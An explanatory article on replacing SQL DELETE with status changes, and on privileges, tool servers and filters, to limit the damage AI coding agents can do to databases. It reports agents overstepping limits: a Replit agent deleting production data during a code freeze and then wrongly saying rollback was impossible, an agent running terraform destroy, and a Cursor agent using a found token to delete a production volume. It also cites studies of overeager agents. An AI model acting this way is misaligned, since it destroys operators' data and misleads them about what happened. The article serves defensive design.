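# Soft deletion for AI agents: replacing SQL DELETE with status changes, and the safeguards this needs

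## Deletion in a database, and why AI agents made it a safety question

Soft deletion means marking a database record as no longer in use instead of removing it. Programmers adopted it long before AI agents existed, largely so that users could recover things they had deleted by mistake. Companies now connect language models to their databases and let the models change records. Some of the people who build these systems use soft deletion as a safeguard and forbid the model to delete anything. When a customer cancels a booking, the model changes the booking's status to "cancelled" but keeps the record. If the model picked the wrong booking, someone can find it and change it back.

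Whether this is a good rule depends on what deletion does inside a database, and on how agents have destroyed data so far.

### Tables, commands and commits

A relational database holds its data in tables. A car-rental firm might keep a table of bookings, with a row for each booking and columns for details such as the customer, the car and the dates. Programs work with tables using a language called SQL. Its SELECT command reads rows, INSERT adds them, UPDATE overwrites values in existing rows, and DELETE removes rows.

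SQL has no way to point directly at a row, so DELETE takes a condition and removes every row that meets it. A condition on the booking number matches one row, but a condition on the price may match thousands. Without a condition, DELETE empties the table, and the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, warns programmers about this. UPDATE also applies to every row that meets its condition. Without one, it writes the same value into every row, and the old values can be lost as completely as if they had been deleted.

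Two other commands work on whole tables. TRUNCATE has the same effect as a DELETE with no condition but runs faster because it does not scan the rows, according to PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE*. DROP "removes the entire object," according to a comparison of the three commands on the tutorial site Baeldung, so the table itself is deleted along with its contents. All three are destructive statements, a term that covers any database command that removes or overwrites stored data.

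A database can undo a deletion that has not yet been committed. A transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. BEGIN opens a transaction, and ROLLBACK undoes its changes if it is still open. COMMIT closes it and, according to a course at Aalto University, "makes all the changes permanent at once". BEGIN is optional, however. By default, PostgreSQL runs in what its *BEGIN* documentation page calls autocommit mode, in which the server wraps each lone statement in a transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds. A program that sends a single DELETE therefore cannot roll it back afterward, unless its client library opens transactions automatically.

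PostgreSQL has no command to undo a DELETE once it is committed. The server logs every change so that it can recover from a crash, but it normally keeps only a few log files and recycles them once it no longer needs them. According to PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, an operator can return to the moment before a bad DELETE only if they have already taken a base backup, which is a copy of all the database's files, and set the server to save each log file elsewhere before recycling it. The operator then restores the base backup and replays the saved log up to the chosen moment. This method can only restore the whole database cluster, so to get one booking back, the operator has to either rebuild a second copy of the cluster and copy the row across, or return the live cluster to the earlier moment and lose everyone's later changes.

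Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) note in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that Apache Cassandra, a non-relational database, takes a snapshot by default before it truncates or drops a table. In most relational databases, however, what an operator can recover depends on what they prepared beforehand.

### Hard and soft deletion

Hard deletion removes a row from the database so that ordinary queries and the application can no longer recover it. Soft deletion keeps the row and marks it, by a flag, a date or a status. In SQL the two look like this:

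```sql
-- hard deletion
DELETE FROM bookings WHERE id = 4127;

-- soft deletion
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 4127;
```

The column in the second example holds a lifecycle status, which records where a booking stands in the firm's business: requested, confirmed, denied or cancelled. After the second command, the customer's name, the car and the dates are still in the table. But the UPDATE overwrites the previous status, which is lost unless something else recorded it, so keeping a row's history takes work beyond soft deletion.

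An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. The model writes a request, a surrounding program carries it out, and the result returns to the model as text. When the tools read and write a database, the operator can restrict them at two points. The first is the tool server, a program that offers the agent a fixed set of operations, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A tool server for the rental firm might offer an operation that cancels a booking but none that deletes one. The second is the database's privilege system. A privilege is a right granted to a login, such as SELECT, UPDATE or DELETE on a particular table. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, only the owner and the superuser, an administrator with unrestricted access, can normally use a new table until someone grants privileges to other logins. An operator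 can therefore give an agent a login that can read and update bookings but not delete them.

Operators also restrict agents in an easier way, by writing the restriction into the prompt, but this is much less reliable than a database privilege. The database checks privileges every time a statement arrives and refuses the statement if the login lacks the right one. No such check enforces a restriction in a prompt. The model reads it along with the rest of its input and usually follows it. Three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 showed how much it matters that the model does not always do so.

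### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain language. In a file named replit.md, he had instructed the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a report by the German technology publisher heise. He had also declared a freeze on code and actions.

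During the freeze the agent ran a command called `npm run db:push`. It later wrote that it had done so because the database appeared empty and it had "panicked". Commands of this kind perform a schema push, which changes a database's tables to match the structure defined in the application's code and can discard data that no longer fits. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes another case in which a request for one new field ended in 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at the production database, which serves real users. Prisma adds that when a data-loss warning halts such a tool in an unattended run, the error message includes the option that overrides the warning.

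Lemkin lost 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Replit at the time used a single database for preview, testing and production, so an agent working on the code was also working on the live data. The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on 19 July, in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback covers, but the agent had no access to it.

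Some retellings exaggerate the incident. Lemkin called the product a demo application, though it held real data, and put his loss at about 100 hours of work. News reports often repeat that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr links those warnings to unauthorised code changes, and The Register reports the remark next to a complaint about 4,000 invented people in a database, so the figure is not a count of how often he told the agent to leave the data alone. The explanation of why the agent acted comes from its own output, which had just been wrong about the rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion. He called it "unacceptable and should never be possible" in a statement that Fortune carried, and his company began to separate development databases from production ones. Each published application on Replit now gets its own production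 database.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community of more than 100,000 people who take standalone courses in data work. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move a different website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. That site and DataTalks.Club both used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description and keeps a state file listing what it has created. Grigorev admits in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

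Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without its list of existing infrastructure, Terraform treated everything as absent and started to build it all again. Grigorev noticed how many new resources were being created, stopped the run, and told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare. The agent unpacked the archive, and the older state file, which listed the real course platform, replaced the current one. The agent then said, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." It explained that using Terraform to remove what Terraform had created would be cleaner. This looked logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

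The command destroyed the course platform's database, private network, load balancers and servers, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the automated snapshots, the nightly copies Grigorev had been relying on. Fortune (2026) reasonably attributed the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Around midnight, Grigorev paid for a higher tier of AWS support, and AWS staff found a snapshot on their side that did not appear in his console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table.

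Grigorev wrote that the incident was his own fault, because he had delegated commands he should have reviewed. His agents no longer run Terraform commands.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and, although no one had asked it to delete anything, set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage disk that holds a database, at the hosting provider Railway.

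The agent needed an access token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The company's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, that he had created the token only to add and remove web domains. The token also had permission to delete volumes. A single call to Railway's API, with no confirmation step, deleted the production database and the backups stored on the same volume in nine seconds.

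On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and staff had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway eventually recovered the data. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up any, and it has since changed its interface to delay every deletion by 48 hours.

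Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token in effect gave full access, and that the company had ignored years of requests for narrower ones. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Either way, a token with far more access than its job required was stored on a disk where an agent could read it.

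Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the answer as a confession. The text lists the rules the agent had broken, including "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. According to the text, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model composes such a text afterwards from the record of the session, so it is decent evidence of which rules were in the prompt but much weaker evidence of why the agent acted.

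### What stopped the damage and what did not

The written instructions failed to stop the agent in all three cases, but for different reasons. Lemkin's rule clearly covered the action, and the agent ran the command anyway. Grigorev's instruction allowed the agent to delete only duplicates, so it depended on the agent knowing which resources were duplicates. Once the state file had changed, the command would no longer destroy only duplicates. The quoted PocketOS rule referred to git commands, which manage versions of source code, rather than to deleting storage volumes. A person would have understood that the prohibition extended to deleting a volume, and the agent drew the same inference in what it wrote afterward.

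A login without the right to delete protects the data even when an agent ignores its instructions. Newer models may well break safety rules less often, but some failures would remain. Crane's incident happened even though he was running the flagship model of the time, with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. The three incidents can't show how often agents break such rules, since hardly anyone publishes a post about an agent that obeyed. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and wanted the enforcement moved into tokens and interfaces. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev similarly argues that boundaries on access matter more than attempts to block every dangerous command.

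Railway's account gives another reason why old interfaces suit agents badly. Its deletion call had served deployment scripts for years, and a script does what its author wrote. Abdelwahab writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, "and that interpretation can drift". This explanation suits Railway because it moves attention from the interface to the caller, but it is still sound, and the company did change the interface. Railway also recommends its own MCP server, whose predefined tools are supposed to make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That assurance is too strong, because a tool server restrains an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the system. The agent at PocketOS bypassed the paths Railway had designed, using a token and a direct call.

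Kaya and colleagues observe that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data each time. That layer was the platform's rollback at Replit, a snapshot that only support staff could see at AWS, and the offsite backups at Railway. Copies within the agent's reach were less safe. Grigorev's automated snapshots were deleted with the database, and for more than a day it appeared to Crane that the backups on his volume were gone too. Neither man had arranged the copy used to recover his data or knew that it existed, so from their standpoint the recovery was luck.

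All this supports barriers outside the prompt, but not a ban on DELETE, which would have prevented neither of the two later incidents. In those, the damage was done through infrastructure tools. Terraform instructed AWS to remove the machine that ran the database, and the call to Railway removed the disk under the database. Neither deletion went through SQL, so the database never checked a privilege. In the Replit case, the schema push did act on the database's tables, but with commands that change their structure. A ban on DELETE would have missed those commands, whereas a login with no right to alter or drop tables would probably have stopped them. The case for soft deletion has to rest on the mistakes agents make when their statements do reach the database, which Kaya and colleagues have since measured.

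Designers can have an agent handle an unwanted record in four ways. The agent can change the record's status and leave the row in place. It can delete the row, provided that a copy survives somewhere the agent cannot touch. It can work in an append-only store, where it adds a new entry for every change instead of overwriting old ones. Or it can erase the record permanently, as the law sometimes requires when the record concerns a person or has been kept for its maximum permitted term. A system may use several of these methods at once, but erasure conflicts with the other three because they all retain data.

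## The case for changing a record's status instead of deleting it

The argument against deleting business records is older than AI agents, and it began as an argument about what deletion means. In *Avoid Soft Deletes* (2009), Oren Eini, a programmer who blogs as Ayende, criticised a common practice. Programmers whose clients would not accept losing any data would add a column called WasDeleted or IsActive to a table, and a "delete" would only set that column. Eini called this easy to build and often wrong, because other records can still point to the hidden one. For example, a customer's record may link to her last order, and after a soft deletion the link leads to an order that officially no longer exists. He wrote that what should happen to an order is a business decision.

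Udi Dahan, a software architecture consultant, took up that last point in *Don't Delete – Just Don't* (2009). He imagined a marketing department that asks to delete a product from the catalogue. If the deletion spread to past orders containing the product, and from them to their invoices, the company would have to redo its profit and loss statements. Marketing actually wants to discontinue the product, which means the company stops buying it and showing it to customers while the warehouse sells off the remaining stock. People say "delete" partly because the word is shorter and partly because they have been used to delete buttons in software for so long.

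Dahan gave other examples. Customers cancel orders, and may owe a fee if they cancel late. Employees retire or lose their jobs, and someone has to arrange their compensation. A company fills a vacancy or withdraws it. Removing a row doesn't deal with the consequences of these events. Dahan proposed replacing the hidden flag with "an explicit business status that users need to be aware of". Customers would then no longer find the discontinued product, but the warehouse manager would see it and know not to reorder.

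A status also lets the software check whether a change is allowed. As Dahan pointed out, the next status may depend on the current one. If the customer already has the goods, cancelling the order means arranging a return, and if the company made them to order, it may charge part or all of the price. A change that is allowed now may not be allowed later. When a program receives only a request to delete row 4127, it can check that the row exists and that the caller has the right to delete it, but it cannot determine what the caller is trying to achieve.

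The news site InfoQ presented Eini and Dahan as opponents in *Deleting Data Is Not a Recommended Practice*, with Eini seeming to leave room for hard deletion and Dahan ruling it out. But they agreed about the hidden flag, and a decade later Eini used examples much like Dahan's. He wrote in *Modeling discussions* that a business cancels an invoice and refunds a payment rather than deleting either, and that it has to get the tax consequences of cancelling an invoice right.

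A user asked Eini how to make the client library for RavenDB, the document database he created, turn every delete call into an update that sets IsDeleted. Eini explained that the library deliberately lacks this feature because silently replacing one operation with another makes it hard to tell what the system is doing. A programmer can instead have the library stop with an error when code tries to delete an invoice.

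This advice suits agents well. If the rental firm's tool server accepted a request to delete a booking but only set a flag, without telling the agent, the agent would receive a success message and might falsely tell the customer that the firm no longer had her data. If the server refuses the request, the refusal becomes part of the model's input and can name the operation the agent should use, such as cancelling the booking and giving a reason.

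### A flag, a date and a status

Programmers use the term "soft delete" for three designs that preserve different amounts of information. Applied to booking 4127, they look like this:

```sql
-- hidden flag
UPDATE bookings SET is_deleted = true WHERE id = 4127;

-- deletion date
UPDATE bookings SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 4127;

-- lifecycle status
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 4127;
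```

A deletion flag is enough when people only need to know whether a record is live. *AgentR* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to find papers for research projects. When a user deletes a project, the system sets the isDeleted flag on the project, its candidate papers and its logs of model usage, all in one transaction. The project disappears from the user's searches, but the logs remain. Background programs check the flag before they make expensive model calls, so the operator doesn't pay for work on a deleted project.

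A deletion date also records when a record was deleted. *Soft Delete Patterns*, from the documentation of the business-management system Gauzy, shows an employee record with a `deletedAt` column that stays empty while the record is in use. Once the column holds a date, the database library leaves the row out of ordinary queries, and a restore function can bring it back. The record also has `isActive` and `isArchived` columns. These three independent markers allow eight combinations, so programmers have to decide how to treat an employee marked as active, archived and deleted at the same time.

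Neither a flag nor a date records why someone's employment ended. CodeOpinion's *Should you Soft Delete?* criticizes IsDeleted for this, because a personnel department needs to know when an employee left, when the departure took effect and why, and it may later rehire the same person. The post accepts flags for simple reference data at the edges of a system, and it advises anyone who has to delete data to actually delete it.

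HockeyStack, which sells AI agents for sales teams, offers both a status field and a soft delete in its API for managing agents' tasks. A task can be pending, completed, dismissed or cancelled. According to HockeyStack's *Soft-delete a task*, setting the status to cancelled "keeps the task visible as a record", whereas deleting the task hides it from listings. Cancelling therefore lets a salesperson looking through the list see that the task was called off.

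The delete operation also returns the same success code whether or not the task existed. Engineers often design operations this way so that a program can safely repeat a request after a network failure. The drawback is that an agent cannot tell from the code whether it supplied the right task number or a wrong but well-formed one.

Microsoft's *Enable Soft Delete in Azure SQL* (2026) recommends soft deletion for databases that AI agents reach through MCP servers, because it is safer and reversible. Its example is a to-do list table with both a State column for each item's progress and a separate IsDeleted flag. Row-level security, a set of database rules that control which rows each login can access, hides flagged rows from the application's login. The application can't restore those rows because it can no longer access them, but an administrator can.

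Hiding deleted records from everyone but administrators keeps the data recoverable, which is most of what a safeguard has to do. But it also hides mistakes from the agent and staff, who are best placed to notice them. If a customer asks the agent to cancel a car rental and says a minute later that she meant her other booking, the agent will search for the first one and find nothing. So will the clerk at the rental counter, unless the clerk has administrator access. If the agent had changed the booking's status to "cancelled" instead, both could still see it.

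### Why the argument is stronger for agents

Unlike the employees Dahan described, who used the wrong word for what they wanted, an agent may choose the right action but apply it to the wrong record. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents handle vague instructions. They built 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target and how much harm a mistake could do, but the correct action stayed the same. In five combinations of agent and model, the agent went beyond what the user had intended in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, either by touching the wrong object or by doing more than the task required.

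These rates are high partly because only one of the 32 versions was the fully explicit baseline and the agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because of vague references, such as "the old one", that fitted several objects. They were only slightly less willing to act when the wording placed the task on a shared production system where nobody could undo a mistake. Operators therefore can't rely on an agent to slow down when an action is irreversible, which gives them a good reason to make the action reversible.

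*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related fault, in which the agent does the task and then something extra. In one test, four agent products were asked to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one was an old settings file containing the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the settings file. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so 17.1% of the time when the prompt left this out. Users rarely spell out such limits. For example, a rental firm's customer might simply ask its agent to "sort out my bookings".

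Both studies tested agents on files and infrastructure, so their rates don't apply to a bookings table, but the same kind of error can occur there. A customer with two reservations who asks the agent to cancel "the old one" might mean the one she made first or the one that starts first.

Keeping the row lets people review a change after it has happened, when a complaint or an odd total gives them a reason to look. The alternative is to have a person approve each change beforehand, which evidently works when that person considers the question. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the one product that stopped to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, against 5.4% to 27.7% for the others. Anthropic reports, however, that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, a figure that Ji and colleagues cite as a sign of pressure to reduce confirmations. Most of those approvals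 may well have been correct, but a person who approves nearly everything is likely to approve some mistakes too, and an agent can produce changes faster than anyone can read them.

Soft deletion also makes data much easier to restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agent systems store and manage what they know, found that the systems it covered were getting better at detecting errors in stored data but could undo the consequences much less often. Some designs try to reverse a faulty step with a compensating one, which the survey points out works only if the original state can be reconstructed. A soft-deleted row still holds nearly all of that state.

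A customer arrives at the rental counter for a car whose booking the agent removed by mistake. If the agent hard-deleted the row, the clerk's search returns nothing, just as if she had never booked. If the agent changed the status, the clerk finds her name, the car and the dates, along with a note that the agent cancelled this booking on Tuesday because she had asked it to cancel her older one. The clerk can see what the agent misunderstood and reopen the booking if the car is still free. If it isn't, the firm at least knows that it owes her an apology and another car.

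Keeping the record is also useful when the agent refuses a request. Suppose the agent turns down a customer because she is too young to drive the car. If the agent then deletes her request, the firm has no evidence that she made it. The firm can't answer her complaint or notice that the agent has been applying the wrong age limit for a month. A row marked as denied records both the request and the refusal.

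HockeyStack's dismissed tasks are a useful example. According to HockeyStack's *Update task status*, a caller must give a reason of up to 2,000 characters when dismissing a task, and the record has a field for the time of dismissal. A reason written by an AI model is no more reliable as an explanation than the confession the agent wrote at PocketOS, but keeping it on record lets a manager compare the stated reason with the firm's rules.

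### A bookings table for a car-rental firm

The rental firm can build all this into one table, written here for PostgreSQL:

```sql
CREATE TABLE bookings (
  id                bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id       bigint NOT NULL,
  car_id            bigint NOT NULL,
  pickup_date       date NOT NULL,
  return_date       date NOT NULL,
  price             numeric(10,2) NOT NULL,
  status            text NOT NULL DEFAULT 'requested'
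    CHECK (status IN ('requested', 'confirmed', 'denied',
                      'cancelled', 'completed')),
  status_reason     text,
  status_changed_at timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now(),
  status_changed_by text NOT NULL DEFAULT current_user,
  CHECK (status NOT IN ('denied', 'cancelled')
         OR status_reason IS NOT NULL)
);
```

The first six columns describe the rental and the last four describe its status. The first CHECK makes the database reject any status outside the list, so an agent can't invent one such as "removed". The second rejects a denial or cancellation with no reason given, but it doesn't check whether the reason is a good one.

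A list of valid statuses still leaves open which changes between them make sense. A transition is a permitted move from one lifecycle status to another, and the firm allows these:

| From | To | Condition | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (new row) | requested | A customer asks for a car | Agent or staff |
| requested | confirmed | The car is free and the customer meets the firm's terms | Agent or staff |
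| requested | denied | No car is free, or the customer does not meet the terms | Agent or staff |
| requested | cancelled | The customer withdraws the request | Agent or staff |
| confirmed | cancelled | The customer has not yet collected the car; a fee may apply | Agent or staff |
| confirmed | completed | The customer has returned the car | Staff |
| denied | requested | The refusal was a mistake | Staff |
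| cancelled | requested | The cancellation was a mistake | Staff |

Any status change not listed in the table is forbidden. For example, a completed rental can't become cancelled, because the customer has already driven the car. If the firm overcharged her, it should issue a refund instead.

The last column allows the agent fewer status changes than the staff. Primo, whose software manages tasks such as equipping new employees, has a similar restriction. Its *Update task status* lets an agent cancel a task that it scheduled itself and that is not yet active, but not complete one. At the rental firm, completing a booking means that somebody has seen the car come back, which the agent cannot do.

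The two moves back to "requested" are easy to forget, but without them the firm would have no proper way to correct the mistakes it keeps on file. HockeyStack's status call, for instance, accepts completed, dismissed and cancelled but not pending, so a caller can't use it to reopen a task. By contrast, *Cancelling and deleting jobs*, from the staff-scheduling software company OnSinch, explains that a cancelled order keeps its original schedule in case the client wants it back or the firm needs to look up what the client first ordered.

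A reopened booking returns to "requested" even if it was confirmed before. The firm may have promised the car to someone else in the meantime, so the booking should go through the availability check again. The earlier status would appear only in a separate history of changes anyway. In *Soft Deletes aren't Append Only model*, Eini similarly preferred the way a bank corrects a mistaken transfer, by adding a second transaction that cancels the first.

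With the table in place, this statement does the work of a DELETE:

```sql
UPDATE bookings
SET status            = 'cancelled',
    status_reason     = 'Customer called off her trip',
    status_changed_at = now(),
    status_changed_by = current_user
WHERE id = 4127
  AND status IN ('requested', 'confirmed');
```

Changing a record's status alters only the four status columns. This matters because an agent can call something a cancellation and still destroy data, and a row with the customer and dates blanked out is of little use to the clerk. When Kaya and colleagues examined what agents had done to a table of orders, they separated soft deletions that only set a marker from those that altered the record's fields.

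The last line checks that the status change is allowed. If the customer has already returned the car, the booking's status is "completed", so the condition matches no row and PostgreSQL reports zero updated rows. The agent can then tell the customer that the cancellation did not go through. Other programs must also check the status. For example, a search for free cars must ignore denied and cancelled bookings. One objection in the blog post *Soft-deletes are bad, m'kay?* is that every query needs such filters.

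Some rows fit none of the five statuses. If the agent enters the same request twice, the customer has not cancelled anything, and marking the duplicate as cancelled will inflate the firm's cancellation figures unless its reports also take the reason into account. A note on a customer's file has no lifecycle, and even Eini thought deleting one was probably fine. The case for a status is strongest for records of dealings between the firm and someone else, where both sides may later need to know what happened.

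The statement protects a booking only if the agent uses it as written. An agent that writes its own SQL can leave out the last line and cancel a completed rental, or it can send a DELETE.

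## How a database can refuse DELETE to an agent

An operator can instruct the model not to delete, give it no tool for deleting, filter its commands, or deny its database login the DELETE privilege. A written instruction is the weakest of these barriers. Restricting tools or filtering commands works only if the agent has no other way to send commands to the database, whereas the database checks privileges on every command sent under that login, whichever program sends it.

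### Instructions and tool descriptions

Programmers keep standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md in a project's main folder. *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database* (Sundarani, 2026) offers five database rules to copy into this file. Under one of them, the agent must never reset a database, drop a table or delete data without the user's explicit confirmation. The only exception is a temporary database the agent created for the task, which Prisma's service deletes after 72 hours anyway.

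Without such rules, Sundarani warns, an agent runs its experiments on whatever database is in the project's settings, often one that the whole team shares. Some agents have also decided that resetting the database was the cleanest way to resolve a conflict between two changes to its structure. A written rule can prevent such mistakes when the agent didn't know how the team works, but it can't guarantee anything. Sundarani calls a rules file "prose, not enforcement", which also describes Lemkin's instructions to the Replit agent.

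The descriptions a tool server sends with its tools, such as advice to use the delete tool only as a last resort, have the same weakness.

### A tool server without a delete tool

It is safer to take the tool away. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, part of a program called Data API builder, has a separate tool for each kind of operation, so an operator can remove deletion and keep the rest. Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* lists six:

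| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `describe_entities` | Lists the tables, views and procedures open to the agent, with their fields |
| `create_record` | Adds a row |
| `read_records` | Searches a table or view |
| `update_record` | Changes a row |
| `delete_record` | Removes a row |
| `execute_entity` | Runs a stored procedure |

If the operator turns off `delete_record` for the whole server, it disappears from the agent's tool list and the agent can't call it. Microsoft recommends this to prevent data loss in production. The operator can also turn a tool off for one table. In Microsoft's example, agents can read an audit log and add to it but can't change or delete its entries. Roles restrict access further, down to single fields.

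The server also limits how much damage one call can do. Both `update_record` and `delete_record` need a row's primary key, the value that identifies it uniquely, so an agent can't empty a table by leaving out a condition. According to Microsoft's *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2026), Data API builder rejects SQL written by a model and composes the statements itself from the values the model supplies. Prisma's MCP server, by contrast, has a tool that lets an agent execute SQL, according to Sundarani, and an operator who leaves it on can't prevent deletion by switching off another tool.

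With `delete_record` turned off, an agent can still use `update_record` to overwrite every field its role allows. It can also use `execute_entity` to run any stored procedure open to it, including one that deletes rows, so the operator has to know what each procedure does. New tables need attention too, because once an operator enables MCP, the server includes every configured table that the operator hasn't excluded. The agent's role then determines what it can do with those tables.

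The tools' descriptions can only make it likely that the agent calls `describe_entities` before anything else, although Microsoft writes that they enforce this order. The missing tools and the roles do restrict the agent, but it could bypass both if it found the tool server's database password, much as the agent at PocketOS found a token. It would then have every privilege of that login.

### Filters that inspect commands

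A filter lets the agent write its own commands but checks each one and blocks those it recognises as destructive. Prisma added such a filter to its command-line program in August 2025. If the program detects that a well-known agent such as Claude Code or Cursor has started it, it refuses to reset a database. Prisma uses the error message to instruct the agent to stop, explain to the user what it was about to do and why it could not be undone, and continue only with the user's explicit consent.

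However, the consent comes back through a setting on the same computer, so Sundarani's rules must also forbid the agent to approve its own request. The filter thus depends partly on the written rules it was supposed to back up. It also covers only Prisma's own commands, not SQL that reaches the database by another route. Sundarani therefore advises operators to give agents disposable databases for risky work and to keep production passwords away from them.

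A filter that searches SQL for forbidden words will miss some ways of removing data, because its authors can't think of them all. The database's own check of a login's privileges is more reliable, because it runs after the database has worked out which tables the statement would change and how.

### Microsoft's recipe for Azure SQL

Microsoft's February 2026 recipe for soft deletion enforces the ban on DELETE in the database. It uses Azure SQL, Microsoft's cloud version of SQL Server, and the to-do list described earlier, in which each item's IsDeleted flag starts at 0.

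The operator first creates a login called TodoDbUser for the application. In a real Azure system, Microsoft notes, this would normally be a managed identity, an account that Azure looks after. The operator then writes a stored procedure, DeleteTodo, which takes an item's number and sets that item's flag to 1. Two grants follow:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON dbo.Todos TO TodoDbUser;
-- DELETE is missing from the line above on purpose
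GRANT EXECUTE ON dbo.DeleteTodo TO TodoDbUser;
```

SQL Server now rejects any DELETE that the application sends for this table, because the application's login lacks the DELETE privilege. The application can still see the items it has soft-deleted, so the last step is to hide them with row-level security. The operator writes a function that uses a row's IsDeleted value to determine whether the current user may see the row. TodoDbUser may see only rows where the flag is 0, while all other users may see every row. A security policy attaches this function to the table as a filter predicate, a condition that SQL Server applies whenever a statement reads the table. Microsoft's *Row-level security* compares this to adding a WHERE clause to each query.

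In Microsoft's demonstration, TodoDbUser soft-deletes the second item, "Walk the dog". TodoDbUser then sees four items, while an administrator still sees five. When TodoDbUser tries to set the flag back to 0, the statement matches no rows and changes nothing.

The recipe removes the objection to soft deletion that every query needs its own filter for deleted rows. SQL Server applies the policy to all of the login's queries, including ones that an agent writes on the spot.

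### Testing the recipe

Microsoft describes DeleteTodo as "the only delete mechanism exposed to the application". That is true of hard deletion but not of soft deletion, because the login also has the UPDATE privilege on the whole table. It can therefore skip the procedure and hide the entire list with one statement:

```sql
UPDATE dbo.Todos SET IsDeleted = 1;
```

Microsoft points out that users can still update rows in ways that make the filter hide them afterwards. Only an administrator can then repair a mistaken update. Because the flag carries no date, an item that someone deleted on purpose last month looks the same as one that an agent hid by mistake this morning, and restoring everything would bring back both.

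Overwriting does more lasting harm. The login can replace the title of every visible item with an empty string, and nothing in the recipe keeps the old ones. The table would still have five rows, but the operator would need a backup to recover the titles.

DeleteTodo doesn't need the UPDATE grant. When a procedure and the table it uses have the same owner, SQL Server does not check the caller's permissions on the table, according to Microsoft's *Customizing Permissions with Impersonation in SQL Server*. This ownership chaining fails if the owners differ or if the procedure builds its SQL as text while it runs, but neither applies here if the operator creates both objects in the usual way. The application presumably has the UPDATE grant so that users can rename items and mark them as completed.

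sommarskog.se's *Packaging Permissions in Stored Procedures* explains how to avoid such a broad grant. The operator puts each permitted action into a procedure and grants the right to run it, instead of a table privilege that would allow much more. With one procedure for renaming an item and another for changing its state, the operator could take the UPDATE privilege away.

#### The optional rule

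Microsoft's recipe ends with an optional rule meant to make attempts to restore an item fail with an error instead of silently changing nothing. The rule attaches the same function to the table again, this time as a block predicate that SQL Server checks after each update. Judging by SQL Server's documentation, this rule would also block the soft deletion itself.

Microsoft explains that an AFTER UPDATE predicate can prevent users from changing a row to values that violate the condition. For TodoDbUser the condition is that IsDeleted equals 0, so the predicate would block a soft deletion, which sets it to 1. Database Journal's *Using A Block Predicate to Restrict Row Updates and Inserts* gives the purpose of such a rule as keeping users from turning a row into one that the filter would hide from them.

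Going through the DeleteTodo procedure should make no difference, because ownership chaining skips the permission check on the table but doesn't change the current user. SQLskills' *Ownership chains and .NET procedure data access code* notes that EXECUTE AS CALLER is the default in SQL Server, so the function would still be checking TodoDbUser when DeleteTodo ran. An attempt to restore an item sets the flag to 0, which satisfies the condition, but the filter stops it by hiding the row beforehand. Microsoft's demonstration doesn't run DeleteTodo with the optional rule in place, so an operator should test this before adding the rule to a live system.

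The rule could still be useful if DeleteTodo ran under another account, which SQL Server allows through the EXECUTE AS clause. The procedure should then be able to set the flag, while a direct UPDATE that set it would fail, though the titles would remain unprotected.

#### A function that names one login

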